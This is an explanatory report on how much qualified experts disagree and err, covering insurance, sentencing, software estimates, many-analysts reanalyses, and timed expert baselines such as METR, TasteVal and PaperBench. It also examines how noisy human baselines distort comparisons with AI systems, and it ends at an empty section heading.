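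Some of the error cancels when a manager adds up several estimates. The difference between a consultant's first and second totals for the six repeated jobs fell to 36%.

Grimstad and Jørgensen are more cautious about disagreement between people. They cite an earlier study in which 14 project leaders estimated the work needed for the same software project. The estimates averaged 28 months of one person's work, with a standard deviation of 18 months. They don't treat this spread as a measure of inconsistency, because the project description was probably incomplete and the leaders may have been planning different software.

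### Which kind of noise is largest?

Most of these studies can't separate all three kinds of noise. The judges in the 1979 survey sentenced each offender only once, so Clancy and colleagues could compare level noise with pattern noise but could not measure occasion noise. Level noise and pattern noise were about equal for prison terms. For fines, judges' reactions to particular facts accounted for 46.3% of the variation, and the general level of their fines accounted for 38%.

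Grimstad and Jørgensen published all 84 of the repeated estimates from their software study, which are enough to divide the noise into its parts, though they did not do this themselves. The split below uses the logarithms of the estimates, so that doubling an estimate counts the same for a small job as for a large one.

| Kind of noise | Share of the noise variance in the software estimates |
|---|---|
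| Level: some consultants give higher estimates than others | About 33% |
| Stable pattern: a consultant's lasting reaction to particular jobs | About 27% |
| Occasion: the same consultant changes the estimate | About 40% |

Seven people and six jobs are too few to measure precisely how much each type of noise contributes. The researchers also chose three consultants who had been accurate in an earlier experiment and three who had been inaccurate, which may exaggerate the level noise. Even so, occasion noise is large here, though averaging one consultant's repeated answers would remove only around two-fifths of the total noise.

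### Do researchers only look where they expect noise?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *When noise influences decision making*, write that "wherever you look at human judgments, you are likely to find noise". But the published audits may miss some firms with little noise, because a firm whose staff always agree has little reason to pay for an audit, and a study that finds no disagreement makes a less interesting paper. They may also miss some very noisy firms. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that many organisations have evidence of a noise problem and prefer not to look at it, because it makes people look bad.

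The melanoma study avoids part of this problem, because the hospitals enrolled suspicious lesions as patients came in and did not pick out difficult ones. Other studies do find close agreement. In *Towards a New Standard* (2025), which tested a way of examining breast tissue during surgery, two pathologists agreed in 97.3% of 146 readings on whether a tumour was present. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite research showing that weather forecasters are much more consistent than stockbrokers. Strong chess players also judge positions similarly, according to Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, who attribute this to years of practice with quick, clear feedback.

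### Experience and confidence

Most professionals don't get feedback like that, which may be why experience helps less than expected. At the two financial firms, employees with at least five years in the job differed from one another by 46% and 62%, almost the same as the staff as a whole. Among the federal judges, years on the bench did not significantly predict the length of prison terms. Neither study had right answers to compare these judgments with, so they don't show whether experienced people are more accurate.

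Grimstad and Jørgensen knew how accurate their consultants had been on earlier jobs, and found no clear link between that accuracy and consistency. The correlation changed direction when they left out one consultant, who was the most consistent of the seven by the median measure but had been badly wrong in the earlier experiment. Consistency doesn't require accuracy, since someone who answered "10 hours" to every question would be perfectly consistent.

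Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues argue that confidence grows with experience whether or not accuracy does, but the melanoma study suggests that confidence is still informative about individual cases. Before each biopsy, dermatologists recorded a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The expert panel later disagreed with 18% of the diagnoses made with the highest confidence and 71% of those made with the lowest, although there were only 14 in the lowest group. A developer with a limited budget for second opinions could reasonably spend it on the answers that experts say they are unsure about.

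## How often do qualified researchers answer the same open-ended question differently?

Researchers have more freedom than underwriters, whose answer is always a price, or pathologists, whose answer is always a diagnosis. An economist who wants to know whether a work permit programme helped immigrants find full-time jobs must decide whom to compare with whom, which years to study, and how to allow for other changes in the economy. Two competent economists can make different, defensible choices.

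A many-analysts study measures how much those decisions matter. The organisers give many independent researchers the same data and the same question, and each chooses a method and reports an answer. Because everyone has the same data, differences between the answers must come from the researchers' choices and mistakes, not from chance differences between samples.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, summarise some well-known examples. Twenty-nine teams analysing the same soccer dataset disagreed about the size of an effect and whether it was statistically significant. Seventy-three teams testing the same hypothesis about social policy couldn't agree whether the effect was positive or negative. But the organisers of such studies may have picked questions on which they expected disagreement.

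### A hundred published findings, analysed again

Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and several hundred collaborators drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 for *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). They gave one claim from each study, with the original data, to at least five researchers. The 457 researchers carried out 504 reanalyses, using the method they thought best and reporting one main result for each.

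The organisers converted the results, where they could, to a common unit, Cohen's d. In its simplest form, this is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the standard deviation of people's heights is 7 centimetres, two groups whose averages differ by 3.5 centimetres have a d of 0.5. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original d, which in the height example is about a third of a centimetre. 57% came within 0.20, a generous margin given that the median original effect was 0.43.

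Researchers agreed more about conclusions than about numbers. In 74% of the reanalyses they reached the original conclusion, in 24% they found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% they found the opposite effect. All the analysts reached the original conclusion on 34 of the 100 claims, and a majority did on 80.

If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of matching the original, five analysts would all match it only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that disagreement is concentrated in certain claims, while others hold up under almost any reasonable method. Nearly half of the claims from experiments had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens. Experimenters control the conditions in advance, which probably leaves analysts fewer decisions to make.

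Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher were no closer to the original results, but most rated themselves highly, so there were few novices for comparison. Other researchers checked some of the analyses and did not find that poor statistical practice caused the variation.

The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects than the original studies, with an average of 0.49 compared with 0.73. Aczel and colleagues can't tell whether the original authors leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts leaned towards small ones, or both. If the original authors leaned towards large effects, the reference solutions a developer takes from published findings are biased as well as noisy.

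These figures may understate the true disagreement. The reanalysts could read the original paper, which may have drawn some of them towards its method, and the organisers left out studies whose results they had tried and failed to reproduce. But some reanalysts may have wanted to find something new, which could have increased disagreement.

### One question, answered three times

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, investigated why researchers disagree. They asked research teams to estimate how much DACA changed the probability that eligible people worked full time. DACA is a US programme that gives some immigrants who arrived as children temporary protection from deportation and permission to work. The teams did this task three times, with less freedom each time, and 146 completed all three rounds.

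| What the teams received | Interquartile range of the estimates | Median estimate | Interquartile range of the sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, with a free choice of method | 3.1 percentage points | 2.6 points | 295,187 |
| The question and a definition of the groups to compare | 4.0 points | 3.4 points | 29,144 |
| The same, with data the organisers had cleaned | 2.4 points | 5.1 points | Almost 0 |

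The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, so extreme answers don't affect it. The figures for the estimates give more weight to teams that reported more precise results.

Defining the groups made the sample sizes much more alike, but the estimates spread out, which suggests that the vague question was not the main cause of disagreement. When the organisers read the teams' code, they found that only 20% to 25% had followed the definition of the eligible group exactly. Many of the departures were tiny, such as including people who arrived at age 16 when the limit was under 16. Four researchers included non-veterans where the instructions called for veterans, probably because they misread the dataset's code for military service. Teams that followed the definition exactly tended to find larger effects, so the estimates formed two clusters and the middle half of them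 covered a wider range.

Cleaning data means deciding which records to drop, how to handle missing answers and how to define each variable. The estimates were closest together when the organisers had done this work, and Huntington-Klein and Portner conclude that cleaning is a major source of variation. The evidence for this is suggestive, because the fall in overall variance was not statistically significant and the teams had already practised on the problem twice by then. Even with clean data, the estimates ran from −81 to +65 percentage points.

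Every team in the last round also used data that the organisers had cleaned, so any mistake in the cleaning would have biased all the estimates in the same way.

A team's estimate in one round barely predicted its estimate in the next, so no one could have corrected for a particular team's habits. The correlation was 0.20 between the first two rounds and 0.08 between the last two. The tasks differed, so this isn't a clean measure of occasion noise, but there was little sign that any teams consistently estimated high or low. Occupation and professional experience didn't predict the estimates either.

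### Which differences are mistakes?

Anyone who reads the code and the instructions can show that confusing veterans with non-veterans is a mistake. But there is no established correct choice of control variables, the characteristics such as age or state that an analyst tries to hold constant. The DACA teams used 333 different sets of them across 435 submissions, though in this case the choice hardly changed the estimates.

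Some defensible choices of measure reverse the answer. Gao and Xiao had AI agents estimate how trading volume in a large US stock fund changed from 2015 to 2024. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because the fund's share price rose. Averaging the two gives growth of about 0.8% a year, which is wrong for both measures.

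Many disagreements are harder to classify. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that weak work by the reanalysts or the original authors may explain some of the disagreements they found. Serious errors do get published. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, cites a check arranged by *The Economist* of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. Several AI models and a human reviewer found at least one grave error in one out of ten papers.

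One way to separate mistakes from legitimate choices is to list the possible analysis choices, rule out the indefensible ones before anyone sees a result, and run the rest. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published papers, using separate AI agents to propose the choices, screen them, run the analyses and check the code. One paper's conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. For two papers, none of the analyses in the final set supported the published conclusion. The published texts largely omitted the choices that mattered most. Gao and Xiao warn against treating these results as verdicts on the papers, because the agents can be wrong about which choices are valid.

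### What one analyst's answer hides

A researcher usually reports a standard error, which shows how much the estimate might have changed with a different sample of people, but not with a different researcher. In the first DACA round, the median standard error was 0.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval about 2.7 points wide. The middle half of the teams' unweighted estimates covered 3.7 points, so someone who saw only one team's answer would think the question was much more settled than it was.

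A single answer also may not show who made the decisions behind it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners analyse data with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The practitioners went along with the agent 86% of the time, but only 15% mentioned it when explaining their choices. A developer who buys a reference solution from an expert today may therefore unknowingly get one that partly reflects an AI model's preferences.

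### Do AI analysts disagree less?

The economist Serafin Grundl gave AI agents the same three DACA tasks. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), the agents and the human teams generally had similar median estimates. Runs of the same model also disagreed substantially, but the humans gave more extreme answers. AI reviewers ranked the human work last on average. Two of the three reviewer models were also among the systems being ranked, though the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced much the same ranking.

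*AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) compared 158 runs of GPT-5.2 with 164 human teams that had tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock index futures. Each answer was a yearly percentage change.

| What the analysts measured | Width of the middle half: humans | Width of the middle half: AI | Width of the middle 80%: humans | Width of the middle 80%: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
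| Market efficiency | 6.7 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Bid-ask spread (a trading cost) | 7.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Clients' share of volume | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Bid-ask spread for clients | 5.9 | 5.9 | 27.1 | 16.2 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 120.2 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 21.4 | 4.5 | 248.5 | 11.5 |

The middle half of the AI runs' answers were closer together than the middle half of the human answers on three questions, equally spread on one and further apart on two. The middle 80% were closer together for the AI runs on five of the six questions, mostly because fewer AI runs gave extreme answers. On clients' use of market orders, though, a tenth of the AI runs reported growth of 120% a year or more, while the human median was about zero. The data were confidential, so the model wrote its code from a description of them and revised it only if it crashed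 or left gaps. That may be why such implausible figures remained.

Huang and colleagues attribute the narrower spread to habitual choices of method. Most runs fitted a straight-line trend to the raw figures, and few removed outliers or the opening and closing minutes of trading, though a fair number of human teams did. Gao and Xiao found similar habits in 150 agents built on two Claude models. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of statistics and every Opus agent used another. In the earlier futures study, 58% of the human teams calculated average relative changes. None of the 150 agents did, though the wording of the instructions may have discouraged it. When runs of one model agree, it may only be because they share a default method, along with any bias in it.

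Less scatter doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes either. An AI check of 1,000 AI-written economics papers, described in the article Cowen quotes, found a severe error in 842 of them. That rate isn't directly comparable to the one in ten for human papers, because the checks differed and the human papers had already been selected by top journals.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that, on the immigration and social policy question that 73 human teams had studied, Codex agents were about as varied in their methods as the humans, and Claude Code agents were nearly three times as varied. The agents' estimates still mostly agreed with the human ones. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), however, independent AI runs on the same data often reached opposite conclusions about whether a hypothesis was supported.

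Feedback seems to affect people and AI agents differently. Donovan (2026) notes in a commentary on Huang and colleagues that four stages of peer review in the human futures study narrowed the range of the middle half of the estimates by 47%. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread among Gao and Xiao's agents almost unchanged. When the agents then read the five top-rated reports, their estimates converged within some types of measure, but mainly because they copied. On trading volume, they copied in opposite directions, with 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switching to shares and 68% of those that had counted shares switching to dollars.

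## How well do experts do on hard technical tasks against the clock?

Timed tasks with automatic scoring show how often experts fail, as well as how much they differ. A programmer who leaves a bug unfixed has failed, and a computer can usually detect it, whereas economists who disagree about a work permit programme may all have made defensible choices.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has paid people to make hundreds of timed attempts at such tasks, because it rates each task by how long humans need to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of these people, called baseliners, were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems while METR recorded their screens, and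 earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. The tasks ranged from looking up a fact on Wikipedia (about a minute) to making a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster (about eight hours).

### How much do two experts' times differ?

When several baseliners finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which suits data where people differ by multiples. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, twice the shorter time and half the longer one.

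In March 2026, an analysis by METR measured the noise in these times. It treated each successful time as the task's "true" length multiplied by a random factor. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

log(time) = log(true length) + error

The error has a standard deviation of 0.78, which puts 80% of single attempts within a factor of about 3 of the true length.

The same figure implies that the slower of two successful baseliners typically takes about 2.1 times as long as the faster one, and more than three times as long in almost a third of pairs. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.78 × √2, or 1.10. Half of all such differences are smaller than 0.67 × 1.10, or 0.74, and e^0.74 is 2.1. On the measure from the insurance audits, a factor of 2.1 is a difference of 71%, compared with 55% for underwriters pricing the same policy.

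Averaging n attempts divides the standard deviation of the error by √n.

| What the rating rests on | Standard deviation of the log error | 80% of ratings fall within a factor of | Two such ratings typically differ by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Two attempts | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Four attempts | 0.39 | 1.65 | 1.45 |
| Sixteen attempts | 0.20 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
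| A researcher's estimate, with no successful attempt | 1.05 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

For a task with a true length of two hours, one attempt will usually give a rating between 44 minutes and 5.4 hours. With four attempts, the rating will usually fall between 73 minutes and 3.3 hours. METR could afford roughly this precision in its 2025 paper, which had 286 successful attempts at about 80 longer tasks, or three or four per task on average. A co-author later put the cost of the baselines at more than $150,000.

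These figures leave out any bias that the baseliners share, and METR's model doesn't separate the three kinds of noise. If the length ratings for twenty tasks come from one slow worker, all twenty will tend to be too long.

### How often do they fail?

The spread in times covers only people who finished. Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts out of about 460 at the longer tasks, a success rate of roughly 62%. (Elsewhere the paper counts 558 attempts, which would lower the rate to 51%.) On the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

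Very short tasks were much easier. METR's staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at questions that take a few seconds, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. This figure is slightly inflated because METR had dropped a few questions that more than one person got wrong.

METR describes an AI model by its time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The same calculation gives the human baseliners a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours on a task.

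Kwa and colleagues think 1.5 hours is artificially low. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for their task, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. Baseliners who were stuck also had a financial incentive to guess quickly or quit, since they could expect to earn more on another task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a critic's post, argues that these imperfect human success rates are still a better standard for AI than a fixed 50%, because people also become less reliable as tasks get longer.

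Both sides have a point, because the failures had different causes. Leaving for a better-paid task is not evidence that someone lacked skill. But someone who lacked the expertise couldn't do the task, and a developer who hired that person to write a reference solution would have received a bad one or none. METR's screen recordings could in principle distinguish the two cases, at least where they show why the baseliner stopped.

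RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering tasks from METR, avoids the problem of early exits by giving baseliners a fixed eight hours per task, with instructions to get the highest score they could. To turn the scores into passes and failures, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. If scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of the experts used to set the pass mark would fail. These experts could also use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than it would have been for unaided people.

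### Slips under time pressure

A time limit can hurt an expert's work in several ways. People in a hurry miss mistakes they would otherwise have caught, and people who run out of time hand in sound but unfinished work. Some also commit early to an approach that can't work, and a few extra hours won't help them unless they start again.

Chess is a good place to study mistakes under time pressure, because online games record the clock and a chess program can grade every move. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, graded human moves in 329,000 positions. The average move was 0.60 pawns worse than the program's best move when players had more than half their time left, and 1.36 pawns worse when they had less than 5% left.

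That comparison misstates the effect of the clock if players who are short of time face easier or harder positions than players who aren't. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that in games where each player had three minutes in total, blunders were more common on moves that players had thought about for longer. The extra thinking probably didn't cause the blunders, since people think longer when they don't know what to do. The study also found cases in which weak players under extreme time pressure blundered less often, because their positions offered fewer chances to go wrong.

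Dziwniel and Lu tried to separate the effect of the clock from that of the position. Ideally, the same player would face the same board twice, once with time to spare and once without. The researchers instead trained an AI model to predict human moves from the board, the clock and the speed of recent play, then showed it the same boards with a different clock. In positions where the players had under 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves and the model on 11.4%. When the researchers changed the model's clock input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

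By this estimate, time pressure causes only about a fifth of the blunders players make in time trouble (2.4 of the 11.4 percentage points). They would have made the rest anyway, because the positions were hard or the players weren't good enough. But the estimate describes a model of human players, and "plenty of time" here still meant fast play. Players with most of their clock left took an average of 4.5 seconds per move, so an hour's thought might have prevented many more mistakes.

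### Unfinished work

Engineering tasks take days, and the main effect of a deadline is often that much of the work isn't finished. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning to reproduce the results of published papers. They had to write all the code themselves, without looking at the original authors' code. Their score was the weighted share of requirements they met on a long list for each paper. The original authors had helped write each list, but the participants couldn't see it.

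Three people separately attempted each of four papers. After a week, the organisers graded the attempts and let only the best one for each paper continue. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours. The average excludes the fourth paper because that attempt ended after 24 hours.

Experts met less than half of the requirements, even though they had chosen the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants. Some of the missing 58.6% was work that nobody had got to, and participants had to guess which results the graders would look for, so it shouldn't all be counted as mistakes. Starace and colleagues don't expect the original authors' code to get full marks either, since it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

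The 48 hours include time when a participant's computer ran experiments overnight, so the person worked for less than 48 hours. But the 41.4% comes from the best of three people, and a typical participant would have scored lower.

Human scores rose slowly in the first few hours, perhaps because people were still reading the paper. OpenAI's o1, one of the stronger AI models at the time, wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then made little further progress. The humans overtook it only after 24 hours, so a comparison that stopped after six hours would have ranked them below o1, even though they were ahead by 36 hours. Starace and colleagues note that RE-Bench found the same pattern.

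AI systems have since improved a great deal. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), several systems scored between 45% and 61% on one of the PaperBench papers. A score on one paper isn't directly comparable with the human average over three papers.

### Choosing the wrong experiments

If experts have enough time and someone else writes the code, the quality of their decisions should matter more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets up AI research tasks this way. The expert decides which experiments to run and describes them in words. For every expert, the same AI system writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results. In a sample task, the expert chooses which web pages in nine languages to train a small language model on, so that it predicts unseen text as well as possible.

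The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had research experience directly related to their tasks. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks. They could use a powerful graphics processor (GPU) for 40 hours, counting only the time when it was busy, and had up to 120 hours in all. None reached the 120-hour limit, and the median expert worked for 67 hours, but the GPU limit could still restrict how many experiments they ran.

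Jaffe and Sherburn found "a large variance in human performance". Differences in coding skill can't explain it, because the experts wrote no code and instead gave instructions to an AI coder. The AI may have added some noise by carrying out similar instructions in different ways. An average of three people per task is also too few to measure the spread on any single task precisely.

Some experts also made better use of their experiments. Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, so a small improvement may be luck. In the human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest researchers used their first experiment to measure this variation, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. If scores vary by 0.02 from run to run, a researcher who doesn't know this may see a gain of 0.01, credit it to a change that had no effect, and spend the next ten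 GPU hours building on that change.

The choice of approach probably mattered too. An AI model classified the final submissions by how much they departed from published methods. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined several known techniques, 8% changed a technique, and 20% only tuned a standard recipe. Most of the AI systems' attempts that needed more than twice as much computing as the best expert's submission also only tuned a standard recipe. This suggests that about one in five experts took an approach with a poor record, though it doesn't prove that tuning was the wrong choice for them.

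Unfamiliarity with the set-up also affected the experts' performance, since an expert on a first attempt is partly learning how the test works. An automatic check rejected an average of 5.6 of the 49 experiments each expert proposed, usually because the description was too vague for the coder to follow. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten. Rejections used no GPU time, so they probably did little harm to the experts' results.

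Jaffe and Sherburn use the best attempt at each task as the human baseline. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two independent attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above. The best attempt may therefore be far better than a developer would get by hiring one of these experts at random, and the gap grows with the variance. The strongest AI system in the test, Claude Opus 5.5, still beat this baseline, typically needing less than half as much computing to reach the same score.

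More attempts per task would show how good a typical expert is, but they are expensive. The average human attempt cost $9,123, mostly in pay, so all 24 cost about $219,000.

### Which attempts count?

TasteVal's baseline includes only the winner. METR's ratings include all the successful attempts at a task but exclude the failures, which distorts the times. Most of METR's longer tasks come from a collection called HCAST. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a post by someone who wrote an HCAST task, points out that baseliners could drop a task when they weren't making progress, and that METR mostly cut them off after eight hours.

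Suppose five engineers would need 2, 4, 6, 12 and 20 hours to complete a task. With an eight-hour limit, only the first three finish, and the geometric mean of their times is 3.6 hours. Without the limit, all five would finish, and the mean would be 6.5 hours. The limit therefore makes the task look just over half as long as it is. It also makes the engineers look less capable, because two who only needed more time are counted as failures.

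In a more extreme example from the contributor, one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. With an eight-hour limit, people who finish either task take between 1 and 8 hours, so the two tasks get about the same rating. But about 78% of people would finish the first task in time, compared with 7% for the second. A developer who publishes success rates next to completion times therefore helps readers spot tasks that look shorter than they are.

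Kwa and colleagues agree that timing only successful attempts makes tasks look too short, especially the longest ones. They chose this method partly because measuring how success rises with time on every task would have taken far more attempts, and partly because they didn't want a task to look harder because a baseliner got bored. Baseliners who gave up lowered the measured success rate, but their effect on the recorded times is less clear. The times are too short if the slowest people tended to quit, but random quitting would not have biased them.

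Errors can also make hard tasks look longer than they are. When nobody finished a task, a METR researcher estimated its length, as happened for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper. METR could check such estimates only on tasks that somebody had finished. On those tasks, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four, but estimates for unfinished tasks may be less accurate. No baseliner completed the contributor's own task. METR's main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusts the tester but is wary of the incentive, and notes that METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

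METR's March 2026 analysis gives another reason why long ratings would be too high. When measurements are noisy, the tasks with the longest ratings are disproportionately those with large positive errors. METR therefore thinks that most of its longest ratings are overestimates. Excluding failed attempts has the opposite effect, lowering the ratings of hard tasks, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. This uncertainty affects AI scores because METR uses these lengths to describe what AI models can do.

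### Outsiders and insiders

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its time ratings for tasks are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because baseliners lack an employee's knowledge of the code, the tools and what colleagues have already tried.

Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers with outside contractors on a handful of real problems in METR's own software. A maintainer fixed a missing folder in five minutes, while a contractor took 81. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. On the four problems with times for both, the contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long. They sometimes had to find out what a basic tool or technique was before they could start. Four problems are too few for a reliable average, but even the smallest gap is much larger than the typical factor of 2.1 between two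 baseliners.

METR designed its main tasks to need little background, so the gap there should be smaller. But in recordings of 50 attempts, its staff found that baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took between 25% and 75% of the time. The measured times for short tasks therefore overstate how long the work itself takes.

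METR's time rating for a hard task may therefore be too short for outsiders, once the people who gave up are included, and much too long for an insider.

Maintainers also graded finished work more consistently than contractors did. When METR had people grade solutions to its software problems, the maintainers' scores correlated with one another at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the contractors' scores.

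## What goes wrong when an AI is compared with a noisy human baseline?

A claim that an AI system matches human experts is also a claim about the experts. Testers choose whose work to compare with the system's, hire people to judge the results, estimate how long each task takes a person, and write the answer key. Errors in any of these steps can change the system's score even when the system stays the same.

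### Which human counts as "human level"?

The gap between the best expert and the average expert grows with the number recruited. The middle column of the table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, but the last column doesn't. If an AI system is exactly as good as the experts, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it beats all k experts with probability 1/(k + 1).

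| Experts who attempt the task | Expected lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations | How often an equally good AI system beats the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 17% |

An AI system as good as the experts would lose to the best of three expert attempts on three tasks out of four. TasteVal sets a high standard in this sense because its baseline is the best human attempt at each task. Recruiting five experts per task would raise the standard further, even if the extra experts were no better than the others. The same effect can favour the AI. If a tester compares the best of eight AI attempts with one expert's only attempt, an equally good system wins eight times out of nine.

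Part of the best score is luck. If occasion noise makes up half of the variance in scores, the best of three experts would score about 0.85 standard deviations above average on the first attempt, but only about 0.42 on a second.

A committee baseline may count a question as solved when most members answer it correctly, or when at least one does. If five experts each answer 70% of questions correctly and make independent mistakes, a majority will be right on 84% of questions, and at least one will be right on 99.8%. Published baselines use both rules. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which collected human scores from the literature, lists a majority vote of five crowd workers for one test of everyday reasoning. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it lists 35%, the share solved by at least one of several teams with about 40 people in all.

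The Policy Lab also placed groups of people on a scale that researchers use to rank AI models. Individual experts in a field scored 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5 scored 2.81, which is above individual experts but below committees. Most of the groups' scores were based on only two to four published results, and some of those results came from one person. Two groups with the same label can also score very differently. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, one sample of experts scored 81.2% and another 69.7%, so an AI system that scored 75% would be above one sample and below the other.

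Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, measured how much an AI model's time horizon depends on which people it is compared with. A model's time horizon is the length of problem, measured by human solving time, at which it succeeds half the time. Project Euler is a website of mathematics problems that usually require some programming, and it records how soon after publication each user solved a problem. They calculated each model's time horizon while varying how many of the fastest solvers were used to set the human time.

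| Human time comes from | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fastest solver | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| The fastest 5 | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| The fastest 10 | 7.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
| The fastest 20 | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| The fastest 50 | 107.1 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

The AI models' answers are the same in every row, yet GPT-5.4's time horizon grows fortyfold. The ranking also changes, with Claude ahead of Gemini in the upper rows and behind it in the last two. The lower rows exaggerate the effect because timing starts when the site publishes a problem, so someone who first looks at it two days later appears very slow. Holmes and Schmitt prefer the fastest five for this reason. They also note that some of the fastest solvers may have used AI.

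### Comparison with one professional's work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system's work with one professional's finished work on each of 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans and product designs. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. The AI system receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then decide by majority whether its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

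A human-level score is below 100%, because a second freelancer exactly as good as the first would sometimes do worse on a particular project. If evaluators always saw a difference and always failed the weaker work, the second freelancer would score 50%. If they usually judged two competent pieces of work equally good, the score would be much closer to 100%. The published results include no second freelancer, so nobody knows where in this range human level lies.

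The reference work may also be better than a typical freelancer's. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers, who had a reason to pick good ones. The researchers then discarded more than half of the roughly 550 projects they had collected.

The best score has risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the results of a mid-2026 update, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the most recent results. Clark (2026) reported a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, in *Import AI 464* in July.

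| Date | AI system | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

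Better models don't explain all of the increase. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each system up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for each of the other two systems.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. They conclude that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job from start to finish.

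### When the judges disagree

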